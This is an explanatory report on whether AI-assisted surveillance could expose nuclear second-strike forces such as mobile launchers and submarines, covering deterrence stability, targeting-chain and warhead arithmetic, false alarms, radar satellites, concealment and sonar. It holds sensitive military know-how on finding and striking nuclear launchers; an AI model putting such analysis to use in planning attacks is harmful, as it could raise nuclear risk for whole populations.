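# Limits on AI-enabled surveillance of nuclear forces: human control, restrictions on intelligence, and the problem of verification

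## Second-strike forces and why their concealment matters

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in stockpiles for potential use. A threat to retaliate is credible only if the state making it could still do so after being attacked. A state's second-strike force consists of the weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of these weapons would survive for the state to retaliate.

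The distinction between owning weapons and having a second-strike force dates from the late 1950s, when there was concern that a surprise attack could cripple the US bomber force on the ground. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) questioned the assumptions to which Western defence policy was returning once the shock of Sputnik had worn off. An editors' introduction to a 1959 printing in Air & Space Forces Magazine concluded that a country's deterrent must rest on the forces it would have left after an attack, rather than on all the forces it has.

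A small surviving force can be enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a single ballistic missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has probably lost any meaningful victory. This also limits what strong states can demand of weaker nuclear states in peacetime. By his estimate, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington cannot push Moscow very far on matters that Russia cares about enough to take nuclear risks over.

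### How states protect their forces

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press list the methods that military planners have relied on to protect nuclear forces: hardening, concealment and redundancy. In practice, redundancy mostly means having a large number of weapons.

Hardening means putting a weapon behind enough concrete and steel to withstand a nearby explosion. It works as long as the attacker's warheads usually miss by a wide enough margin, and Lieber and Press argue that they no longer do. They estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. Concealment instead protects a launcher by keeping the attacker from knowing where to aim, so the launcher itself may be quite fragile.

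A large force is harder to destroy because some fraction of it will probably escape. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, shows with the example of a treaty limiting missiles on both sides that a measure that looks like disarmament can make surprise attack more attractive. If a state needs some minimum number of missiles to survive the first strike, a lower ceiling can leave it with too few. Lieber and Press raise a related objection to modern treaties, which is that cuts to nuclear weapons alone reduce the number of targets while the sensors and conventional weapons aimed at those targets keep improving.

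The main types of nuclear force combine these protections differently. A missile silo is hardened, but its location is fixed and usually known. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can hit separate targets, and Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy missiles in up to ten silos. The owner of the silos therefore has a reason to fire before the attack arrives.

A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, is much less hardened than a silo, but it can move. It can hide under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and drive away before anyone acts on an old sighting. Russia and China use mobile launchers. The United States does not because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads.

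Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) on patrol are the best concealed nuclear forces. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are hard to hear over the background noise of the sea. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. In port, however, an SSBN is a large target at a known location. Britain keeps at least one of its four SSBNs at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard, so the survival of its entire deterrent usually depends on whether an enemy can find that one submarine.

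Bombers are the most exposed nuclear forces when parked, because they are easily damaged and stand on known airfields. Their safety depends on dispersal or taking off in time. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to damage several of Russia's strategic bombers. By Kristensen and Korda's count, the fleet fell from around 67 aircraft to about 60, and Russia spread many of the rest across other bases.

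National forces mix these types according to geography, money and politics:

| State | Main nuclear forces, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 400 missiles in silos, 14 SSBNs, 65 nuclear-capable bombers |
| Russia | Silo and mobile missiles (324 launchers), 13 SSBNs, about 60 bombers |
| China | Silo and mobile missiles, 6 SSBNs, about 20 bombers |
| United Kingdom | 4 SSBNs only |
| France | 4 SSBNs, about 50 aircraft |
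| India | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a small SSBN force |
| Pakistan | Land-based missiles and aircraft; a sea-based missile in development |
| North Korea | Land-based missiles; no submarine missile thought operational |
| Israel | Aircraft, land-based missiles and possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles |

These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates. Such estimates have become harder to make since New START expired in February 2026. It was the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their strategic deployments.

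### Counterforce and the two kinds of stability

Counterforce is the targeting of an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. A counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike. To carry one out, the attacker must locate nearly all of these targets at about the same time. The attacker relies on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the satellites, aircraft, underwater sensors and analysts that collect and interpret information about an opponent's forces. Artificial intelligence matters here mainly because it can sort through far more sensor data than human analysts can.

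An attacker could disarm an opponent by destroying its weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, described two other methods. The attacker could disable the opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry launch orders, so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the opponent launched. An attacker could also combine these methods, since a defence that would fail against a full salvo might stop the few missiles left after a strike.

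A state's counterforce capability therefore depends on how its forces interact with its opponent's. Leitenberg (2026) makes this point about US counterforce weapons, stressing how well each side has hardened and dispersed its weapons, how accurate the attacker's weapons are, and whether the state counting on its capability has already been attacked. The last factor is troublesome because a state that can disarm its opponent only by striking first has a reason to do so.

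*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), follows the usual division of stability into two kinds. Crisis stability means that no side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that no side has reason to enlarge its nuclear force.

A hypothetical case shows how surveillance affects both. State B has 40 mobile launchers and believes that ten survivors would be enough to deter its stronger rival, State A. At first, A can locate only ten launchers at a time, so 30 would survive an attack and B can wait out a crisis. Then A acquires better satellites and software and can locate 36, so only four would survive, though A's intentions may not have changed.

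Suppose now that a crisis breaks out and B must decide whether to fire first. Call the cost to B of a war it starts W, and the cost of waiting and then suffering A's first strike L. If waiting leads to peace, the cost is zero. With p as the probability that A is about to attack, firing first looks better to B when

p × L > W, or p > W / L.

While B's launchers are well hidden, B loses little extra by waiting, because it can retaliate either way. If W is 90 and L is 95, B would have to be about 95 per cent sure of an attack before firing made sense. Once the launchers are exposed, B risks losing the whole force by waiting. If L rises to 180, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. These figures are arbitrary, but the more B stands to lose by waiting, the weaker the evidence on which it might act.

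B has other ways to respond, but each is dangerous. It could adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack and before the attack lands. Its launchers would then no longer have to survive, but a false alarm could start a war. It could delegate launch authority to commanders in the field so that a strike on the capital would not prevent retaliation, but more people could then start a nuclear exchange. It could also build more launchers. If A can still find nine launchers in ten, B needs 100 to expect ten survivors, and A would have to decide how to interpret B more than doubling its force.

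A can work out that B may now fire on weaker evidence. This gives A more reason to fear a first strike and therefore more reason to launch one, even if neither side wants war. B will foresee this too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could compound in this way and trap even two rational players who understood their predicament.

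Real governments show parts of this pattern, though usually with mixed motives. Kristensen and Korda describe China as developing a high-alert missile posture to reduce its vulnerability to a large pre-emptive attack. The US Department of Defense assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first. Su and colleagues say nobody has yet tied AI directly to China's early-warning work, but they cite Tsinghua University researchers who describe growing worry in China and Russia that better tracking will threaten mobile launchers.

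Stronger states also have reason to worry. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued for a mobile US missile in case AI and new sensors expose American submarines in the future. A state cannot inspect its rival's intelligence analysis, so it has to plan for capabilities it cannot rule out. If it believes its forces are exposed, that belief can do much of the same damage as actual exposure.

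Lieber and Press argue that counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, may discourage that opponent from starting a conventional war and could save lives at home and among allies if deterrence failed. They concede that it may also set off arms races and push rivals into dangerous deployments. Any government asked to give up some of its surveillance would weigh the resulting loss of counterforce capability, and the United States, which has the most to give up, would presumably weigh it heavily.

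### Two proposals

The debate over AI and nuclear forces involves two main safeguards. One is human control, which requires that people rather than machines make the decisions that lead to nuclear use. The other is mutual restraint on counterforce-relevant intelligence, meaning information precise and recent enough to aim a weapon at a nuclear launcher, submarine or command post. Rivals would agree to limit how they gather that information or use AI to extract it.

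Human control has far more diplomatic support than restraint on surveillance, on which states have hardly agreed even in principle. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on the principle of human control, but very little on which actions it covers beyond the final decision to launch. On surveillance, Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on useful military capabilities and suggest limits on particular behaviours instead, modelled on Cold War agreements that set rules for dangerous encounters between US and Soviet forces. Their examples of activities that such rules might address include an Australian, British and American trial of AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and China's use of a radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, to image the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

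A state can benefit from helping a rival keep its weapons safe, because a rival that is less afraid of losing its launchers is less likely to launch in a panic. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued more generally that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a serious military policy, and that a state may improve its own position by cooperating with its enemy.

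In the example, the two proposals affect different quantities. Human control might give B a better estimate of p, if people catch false alarms that a machine would pass on, but B's leaders would still face the same losses if they waited. Surveillance limits aim to reduce those losses, L, by keeping more of B's launchers hidden. They would work only if B believed that A was complying with them, and A's analysts work in secret, with satellites and software that have many other uses. For each proposal, the questions are whether it would make deterrence more stable and whether one state could check that another was complying.

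## What an attacker must know to carry out a disarming strike

An agreement to limit counterforce-relevant intelligence would have to spell out what the term covers, because states collect a great deal of information about each other's nuclear forces and most of it could not guide a weapon. Information that could guide one must be both precise and recent, and a single condition can express these two requirements. Let e be the error in the reported position, v the target's speed, and R the radius within which the attacker's weapon would destroy the target. Let t be the time late, the time between the last reliable fix on a moving target and the arrival of the weapon. The information is good enough when

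e + v × t ≤ R.

A silo does not move, so an accurate position from ten years ago still works. A mobile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 3 km of its last known position after four and a half minutes, even if that position was exact. Whether a position is good enough to strike depends on the attacker's weapons as well as its sensors. A larger warhead has a larger lethal radius, and a faster missile gives the launcher less time to move, so one state could act on a satellite photograph that would be useless to another.

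An attacker needs much less information to count weapons than to target them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) cites a Pentagon report that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024. The Bulletin also infers, from the number of garages at the bases, that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, one of its newest intercontinental missiles. Neither number provides an aim point, but an attacker would still want the count to know whether it had found every launcher.

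Warning of attack relies on sensors that detect missiles after they have left their launchers. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Hooda, 2020) describes the US system: infrared satellites detect missiles while their engines are still burning, and radars with a range of 4,800 km then help classify them. Warning systems can also tolerate some errors that would make a targeting system fail. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) finds that US doctrine for regional conflicts accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces. An attacker that strikes a false location, however, uses up a warhead and leaves the real launcher intact.

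General military surveillance is the hardest category to separate from surveillance of nuclear forces, because the same satellites, drones and software can follow both tanks and nuclear launchers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Loss sees finding mobile launchers as another possible use. The two uses differ in what analysts look for and how recent the target's known location is when a weapon arrives.

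### The targeting chain

For each target, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it, locate it, track it, pass its position to a weapon, strike it, and assess the result. The target survives if any of the first six steps fails, and if the assessment fails, the attacker does not know whether to strike again.

Detection, the first step, means only that a sensor registers something. Lieber and Press modelled this step for North Korea in 2017. According to Loss, they calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight drones could keep about 97 per cent of the roads under continuous watch. A launcher on the other 3 per cent, or inside a tunnel, would escape detection.

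Loss objects that this analysis assumes the attacker will recognise every launcher its sensors capture. During the 43-day Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on radar and infrared sensors.

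Nuclear launchers may be easier to recognise than Scuds were. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that most countries separate the launch crew from the warhead crew for safety, and that guards and warhead crews add communications an opponent can monitor. Precautions against unauthorised launch can therefore reveal a convoy. An opponent can also follow the vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras.

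After detecting a launcher, an attacker must find its coordinates. An intercepted radio message might reveal that a brigade has left its base without revealing where any of its launchers are. The attacker must then track the launcher to keep the coordinates current until the weapon lands. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) studied whether a proposed US system of radar satellites could track China's DF-31 missile. Li doubted that it could if China took relatively simple countermeasures, but also concluded that the size of the US arsenal left the missiles' survival in doubt. One countermeasure is to move launchers only when no sensor is overhead, so that the attacker's uncertainty grows with each gap in coverage, according to a research proposal that the Stanton Foundation (2021) published as an example for grant applicants.

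Someone then has to approve the target and get its position to a weapon in time. Loss notes that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands pooled their work on likely Scud routes and hiding places and plotted "kill boxes." No Scuds appeared, so the plan was never tested.

The strike itself may be the easiest step in attacking a mobile launcher. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers such launchers easy to destroy if the attacker has accurate, up-to-date positions. The weapon must still reach the launcher, and aircraft or drones that circle until one appears need control of the air. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), doubts that the United States would have that control in a war with China.

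Small failure rates add up along the chain. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of success at each of the first six steps, provided the previous step succeeded, it destroys the target about 94 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the figure falls to about 74 per cent.

### What a delay costs

The effect of time late is easiest to see in a simplified case, with numbers that describe no particular missile. Suppose that a launcher is moving at 40 km/h and the fix on it is 30 minutes old when the weapon arrives. The launcher may then be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,257 square km. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square km, and division gives about 44 warheads for a single launcher. At five minutes late, the launcher is within 3.3 km, the area is about 35 square km, and the same division gives one or two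 warheads. In general the number is about

(v × t / R)²,

so cutting the delay to a sixth cuts the number of warheads to a thirty-sixth. Anything that adds minutes to the delay has the opposite effect, which makes time late a useful measure for judging a restriction on surveillance. These figures are minimums, since circles cannot fill an area without overlapping. Complete coverage would take more than 50 warheads in the first case and three in the second.

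Heavy launchers keep mostly to roads rather than moving freely over open ground. On a single road without junctions, a launcher would be somewhere along a 40 km stretch, which seven warheads could cover. A dense road network brings the number of warheads back up towards 44. Rivers and mountains shrink the area a launcher can reach, but hills and tunnels can shield it from blast. A launcher that stops to hide travels less far than the calculation allows, though the attacker may not know that it has stopped.

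Missile flight time is a harder constraint. Hooda estimates that a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, which would use up the whole delay in the first case. If analysis and orders took another ten minutes, the attacker would need about 79 warheads. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened trajectory could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. With no other delay, the attacker would then need about five warheads. A time late of five minutes would probably require a weapon that is already near the target or can change course in flight as new positions come in.

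### Why "nearly all" is not enough

Suppose now that the defender has 100 launchers and that the attacker destroys each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would still face retaliation more often than not. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.95 per cent against each one.

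The independence assumption is probably wrong, and it strongly affects the results. Suppose the attacker's software recognises every launcher on 95 days out of 100, and on the other five days some new camouflage hides them all. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 survive. Correlated failures therefore make complete success much more likely than the table suggests, but they also make total failure a real possibility.

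Correlation can come from either side's choices. An attacker that relies on one image-recognition system for every target has a single point of failure, which the defender could exploit by tampering with the system's training data. A defender that keeps its launchers at a few bases, or directs them through one communications network, lets the attacker find many of them at once. The attacker may not know which of these applies. Loss argues that nobody can validate such a system without using it on the real problem, and a test against another state's nuclear forces would risk nuclear escalation.

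In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile forces after years of intelligence work, which included smuggling drones into the country. According to CSIS, Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next waves. This was a considerable success against conventional missiles, but if they had carried nuclear warheads, the first two waves would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

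The same result would look better to a government that believed nuclear war was coming anyway. Damage limitation means destroying as many of the enemy's weapons as possible so that fewer land, and it requires much less than a disarming strike. Glaser and Fetter (2016) treat whether the United States should preserve and improve such a capability against China as a central question of US nuclear strategy. Loss warns that leaders who thought an attack was imminent might judge imperfect intelligence "good enough" for a pre-emptive strike. Intelligence can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it could never support a confident disarming strike.

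### False alarms

An attacker can also fail by flagging too many false targets. If a country has 100 launchers among a million vehicles, a detection program that correctly flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles will produce 99 true targets and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be right. Sending one warhead to each flagged vehicle would take about 1,100 warheads, compared with the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side for all purposes.

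A second sensor with the same error rates would cut the number of false targets to about one and still detect 98 launchers, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But the tanker trucks in Iraq resembled launchers on both radar and infrared, so some of the same vehicles would probably cause false alarms on both sensors. The attacker could also narrow the search by slowly mapping bases and roads in peacetime. If that ruled out all but 10,000 vehicles, the original program would raise only about ten false alarms in a crisis.

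The scarcity of launchers also makes detection software harder to train, because there are few pictures of real launchers and a great many of other vehicles. Loss explains that a program rewarded for accuracy may therefore learn to flag launchers rarely or never. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Artificial pictures of launchers can fill the gap, but they may teach the program to flag ordinary vehicles that look similar. Image recognition has improved a great deal since Loss wrote in 2019, but the false-alarm arithmetic still applies to any detector that makes mistakes, and defenders can cause more mistakes with decoys. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technologies in combination to permit persistent tracking of mobile nuclear forces, but also to give defenders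 new ways to deceive.

### Wu Riqiang's model of China's forces

Some analysts have tried to estimate how many weapons a real country would have left after a disarming strike. Wu Riqiang, a former missile engineer who teaches at Renmin University of China, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange in *Living with Uncertainty* (International Security, 2020). Wu used it to test whether China could have retaliated after an attack by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 or 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured".

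Wu's model assumes that China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites in a crisis, which gives an attacker several chances to detect them. CSIS used the model, with detection probabilities derived from Wu's study, to estimate the results of a US strike on China's forces in 2025 and on a notional force in 2035. It estimated that none of China's silos would currently survive, and that no more than two or three silo-based missiles would survive in 2035, assuming that half of China's intercontinental missiles carry warheads in peacetime. Few mobile launchers would survive a peacetime attack either. More would survive on high alert in the 2030s, but at most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons each, assuming that US surveillance keeps improving.

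The silo results depend on China waiting for US warheads to land before it launches, which it might not do once it has a reliable early-warning system. CSIS also finds that an attack on China would use up too many US warheads, assuming that Washington must hold half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Even a force of 30 Chinese warheads would pose a threat. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* credits the United States with 44 missile interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If they covered the 30 warheads as evenly as possible, and China used no decoys, about ten warheads would still get through.

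Wu concludes that China has set itself a very low standard for effective deterrence. An earlier article by Wu, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, describes a strategy of "first strike uncertainty", in which China tries to ensure that an attacker can never be confident of complete success. The uncertainty has to be large enough to deter, so slight doubt may not be sufficient. *Merits of Uncertainty*, a Belfer Center seminar summary, adds that China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability. China's warhead storage fits this priority. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that nearly all the warheads are thought to be stored away from their launchers, so a launcher that escaped a surprise attack might have nothing to fire.

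Chinese officers have made more confident claims. In the South China Morning Post report *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu quotes the former colonel Wang Xiangsui as saying that a network of tunnels helps give China a credible second strike. A retired officer has good reason to say this in public whether or not it is true. CSIS counters that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites, or block access to them, with conventional weapons. That does not show it could do so at every Chinese site within the same hour, which is roughly what a disarming strike would require.

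### Hard cases

A satellite image of a garrison can be used both to count launchers and to target them. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are fixed targets, and that tracking matters only after they disperse. While the launchers are in garrison, v is zero and the image passes the test for counterforce-relevant intelligence if the attacker can strike before they leave. Once they have gone, an image of the garrison shows only an empty building. The attacker could still use it to decide where to begin a search, and a series of images taken minutes apart might show which way the launchers went.

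A definition that covers only launchers, submarines and command posts leaves out warhead depots. A state that stores its warheads separately could lose its ability to retaliate if an attacker destroyed them before they reached the launchers. Hooda describes a central complex in Taibai County that stores most of China's warheads, and a system that would send them to missile brigades at the second of three alert levels. For China, at least, a definition meant to protect the second-strike force would probably have to include the depots and the convoys that carry warheads from them.

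A sonar track of an unidentified submarine may be precise and only seconds old, but the submarine could be either an SSBN or an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines. Navies have ordinary reasons to follow attack submarines, especially in wartime. Pimpale notes that some attack submarines may carry nuclear-armed missiles too, so even correctly identifying the submarine might not show whether it is part of the nuclear force. The attacker may not need to know. A country has a million vehicles but at most a few dozen submarines, and a navy following ten unidentified submarines could try to sink them all. The track should therefore count as counterforce-relevant if the submarine might be an SSBN and the navy has a weapon in range, even when its crews are looking only for attack submarines.

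## How far AI has made mobile launchers and submarines easier to find

Mobile launchers and submarines both survive by staying hidden, but they are hard to find for different reasons. A launcher is large and visible from above, but it has to be told apart from thousands of other trucks. Submarines resemble little else in the sea, but sensors pick up very little evidence of them. AI is good at sorting large numbers of images, so it should help more on land. At sea, it can help only if sensors have already picked up some trace of a submarine.

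Experts have both overestimated and underestimated how well these searches work. The aircrews who hunted Scuds in 1991 were too confident. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe experts who were not confident enough. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought the Soviet Union too large and closed for the United States to find its bomber bases. But US intelligence was debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from Soviet territory after the Second World War, and military planners used the results to choose targets. From 1960 the Corona satellites photographed the whole country. Long and Green argue that scholars later also underestimated how well the United States could find submarines and mobile missiles. Their evidence is historical, and they take no position on whether a US first strike would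 have worked at any particular time.

### Radar satellites and launchers

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground and records the echoes as it moves along its orbit. A computer combines echoes from many points on the path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Microwaves pass through cloud, and the satellite supplies its own illumination, so it works at night. Pimpale reports that commercial SAR satellites can show details as small as 25 cm.

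No radar can search everywhere in full detail at once. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation says that space-based radar has three operating modes, one of which detects only moving targets while another has a limited field of view. It argues that analysts who ignore these limits have overestimated what the sensors can do. Once a launcher parks, the moving-target mode no longer detects it, and the searcher needs some idea of where to point a narrower beam. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) also used to have trouble imaging moving vehicles, though Pimpale says that better signal processing now allows even commercial satellites to image a moving truck.

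Lieber and Press's North Korean model, which Loss describes, comes from their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*. In the model, 20 radar satellites make up to 50 passes a day, or about one every 29 minutes if evenly spaced. The model calculated coverage and did not test whether the satellites could find a launcher. Pimpale estimates that a real satellite now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, which roughly matches the model. But a satellite overhead may be pointed at the wrong road or collecting images for someone else.

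The longer the gap between satellite passes, or revisit time, the harder it is to recognise the launcher again. After 30 minutes, the launcher in the earlier example, moving at 40 km/h, could be anywhere in about 1,257 square km. If that area holds one heavy vehicle per square kilometre, the searcher must pick the launcher out from more than 1,200 vehicles after every gap. With a one-minute gap, the area shrinks to about 1.4 square km, which would hold one or two vehicles. The searcher then has to recognise the launcher only once, perhaps as it leaves its garrison, and can follow it from there. However, at the rate in Lieber and Press's model, a pass every minute would require about 576 satellites.

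The United States is working towards continuous coverage. According to Pimpale, it is developing satellites that can track moving vehicles, with the first launches planned for 2028. They are meant to replace an older radar aircraft, the E-8. Pimpale thinks the satellites will almost certainly be able to tell tanks from trucks, because the E-8 could. That inference is reasonable, but an aircraft flies much closer to its targets than a satellite does. Telling tanks from trucks also may not be enough to identify a missile launcher, which is itself a kind of truck.

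### What automatic recognition adds

Continuous coverage would produce far more images than people could examine. An image classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with a particular object, then looks for those patterns in new images. Governments are spending heavily on this technology. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh (2024), describes US plans for a $700 million programme to label satellite images and Indian plans for 50 surveillance satellites equipped with AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) traces similar Chinese work to 2015, when a state-owned missile maker began to develop software that recognises targets and combines data from several radars.

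Budgets and contracts show only what states want to be able to do, and no government has published how often a program finds a rival's nuclear launchers when their crews are trying to hide them. In 2019 Loss judged that AI would improve this search only marginally. Software has improved greatly since then, but the shortage of pictures of real launchers, especially well-hidden ones, is harder to fix.

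Su and colleagues mention a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that imaged the US naval base at Norfolk. This is probably the Taijing-4 03, which Saalman lists among the Chinese systems thought to use AI. A satellite that analyses its own images could save time by sending down a short list of coordinates instead of a very large file. But Norfolk is a fixed base, so imaging it does not show that the satellite could find a moving launcher, let alone a submarine at sea. Saalman also warns that open sources do not always show what the AI in such systems does.

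Images are more useful when analysts combine them with intercepted signals. A radio transmission may show that a missile unit has moved, and roughly where, so that a satellite can search one district instead of a whole country. That also reduces false alarms. Long and Green report that the United States invested heavily in intercepts to track Soviet mobile missiles, at a time when outside analysts assumed that the launchers would hardly ever transmit. Pimpale suggests a newer source, video from civilian dashboard cameras, which an attacker could collect from social media or steal, though it would provide only occasional sightings. AI could match these sightings with satellite images much faster than people can.

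### How a launcher can stay hidden

Mobile launcher crews can avoid detection by moving only when no satellite is overhead. An attacker can shorten these gaps by adding more satellites or, as Pimpale suggests, dummy satellites that force crews to hide just as often. Once the gaps are too short to move in, crews need permanent cover.

Mountains provide some protection. SAR looks sideways, so a ridge casts a radar shadow, and even a constellation that views the ground from several angles can miss the bottom of a deep valley. Where there are no mountains, Pimpale considers tunnels the best protection. These could be simple, because a fine metal mesh over a road blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven door does. An optical satellite looking straight down can see through the mesh, but only by day and in clear weather, and a layer of opaque fabric blocks its view.

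Pimpale then considers lasers that would detect exhaust gas seeping out of the tunnel. Satellites already measure methane from industrial sites, but detecting one truck's exhaust from orbit would need much more powerful lasers and more sensitive instruments. The United States has announced no plans for either. The method is still conjecture, as are the proposed countermeasures, such as sealed tunnels and electric launchers.

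Decoys can protect launchers even when an attacker sees them, because the attacker can't tell which are real. With three convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker has four times as many targets to hit. But the decoys must move and behave like launchers, which takes crews and money. Jamming can drown out a radar's echoes with noise or, with detailed knowledge of the receiver, create false echoes. But a jammer's powerful transmissions give away its position, so a launcher's owner would also need jammers in places where there were no launchers.

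AI classifiers add weaknesses of their own. SIPRI's 2024 paper explains that an opponent can make a model misidentify images by corrupting its training data or altering the input it receives in use. Developers can train models to resist such manipulation, but this often makes them worse at detecting unfamiliar threats. The launcher's owner is unlikely to know which model the attacker uses, and so cannot be sure that a disguise will work. The attacker also cannot be sure that the software has found every launcher, because it gives no alert when it misses one.

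Pimpale estimates that most of these countermeasures, which are low-tech, would take a few months, while a state with a large lead in AI would still need two to four years to build a full surveillance system. An owner who noticed the satellites being launched could have the mesh in place before they were all in orbit. Pimpale therefore sees a large advantage in building the system secretly, and suggests that a state might turn an existing communications network, such as Starlink or China's Qianfan, into a radar system. Starlink's satellites cannot produce strong enough radar pulses, so they would need new hardware or a separate transmitter, and Pimpale doubts that the project could stay secret.

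### Listening for submarines

Passive sonar, the main tool for finding submarines, listens for sound without emitting any. Sound travels faster in warm water and under high pressure, so it is slowest between the warm surface water and the high-pressure water near the bottom. Sound waves bend towards this slow layer, called the deep sound channel, and can travel along it for hundreds of miles with little loss.

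During the Cold War the United States used the channel with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to come within reach of the United States. Long and Green write that SOSUS could not pinpoint a submarine there, but it gave aircraft and attack submarines an area to search. The attack submarines sometimes followed a Soviet ballistic missile submarine for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, US submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

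This is the best evidence that a navy can track an opponent's SSBNs, but the tracking depended on noisy submarines and favorable geography. By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in bastions, defended waters near the Soviet coast that were too shallow for the deep sound channel. According to Pimpale, the United States turned to hydrophones towed behind ships and to taps on Soviet undersea cables. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled of the mid-1980s that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In 2018, a retired senior naval intelligence officer said that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese SSBNs at the start of a crisis. Pimpale infers that the United States cannot track Russia's quieter SSBNs either. Outsiders cannot check either officer's statement because the capabilities are classified.

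A simplified version of the equation that sonar engineers use shows what AI could add. A passive sonar detects a submarine when

S − T − N + G ≥ D.

S is the loudness of the submarine, T is the loss of sound on its way to the hydrophones, and N is the background noise. G is the gain from combining and processing the output of many hydrophones, and D is the margin above the noise that the operator requires before reporting a detection. All five are in decibels, so an increase of ten means ten times the power.

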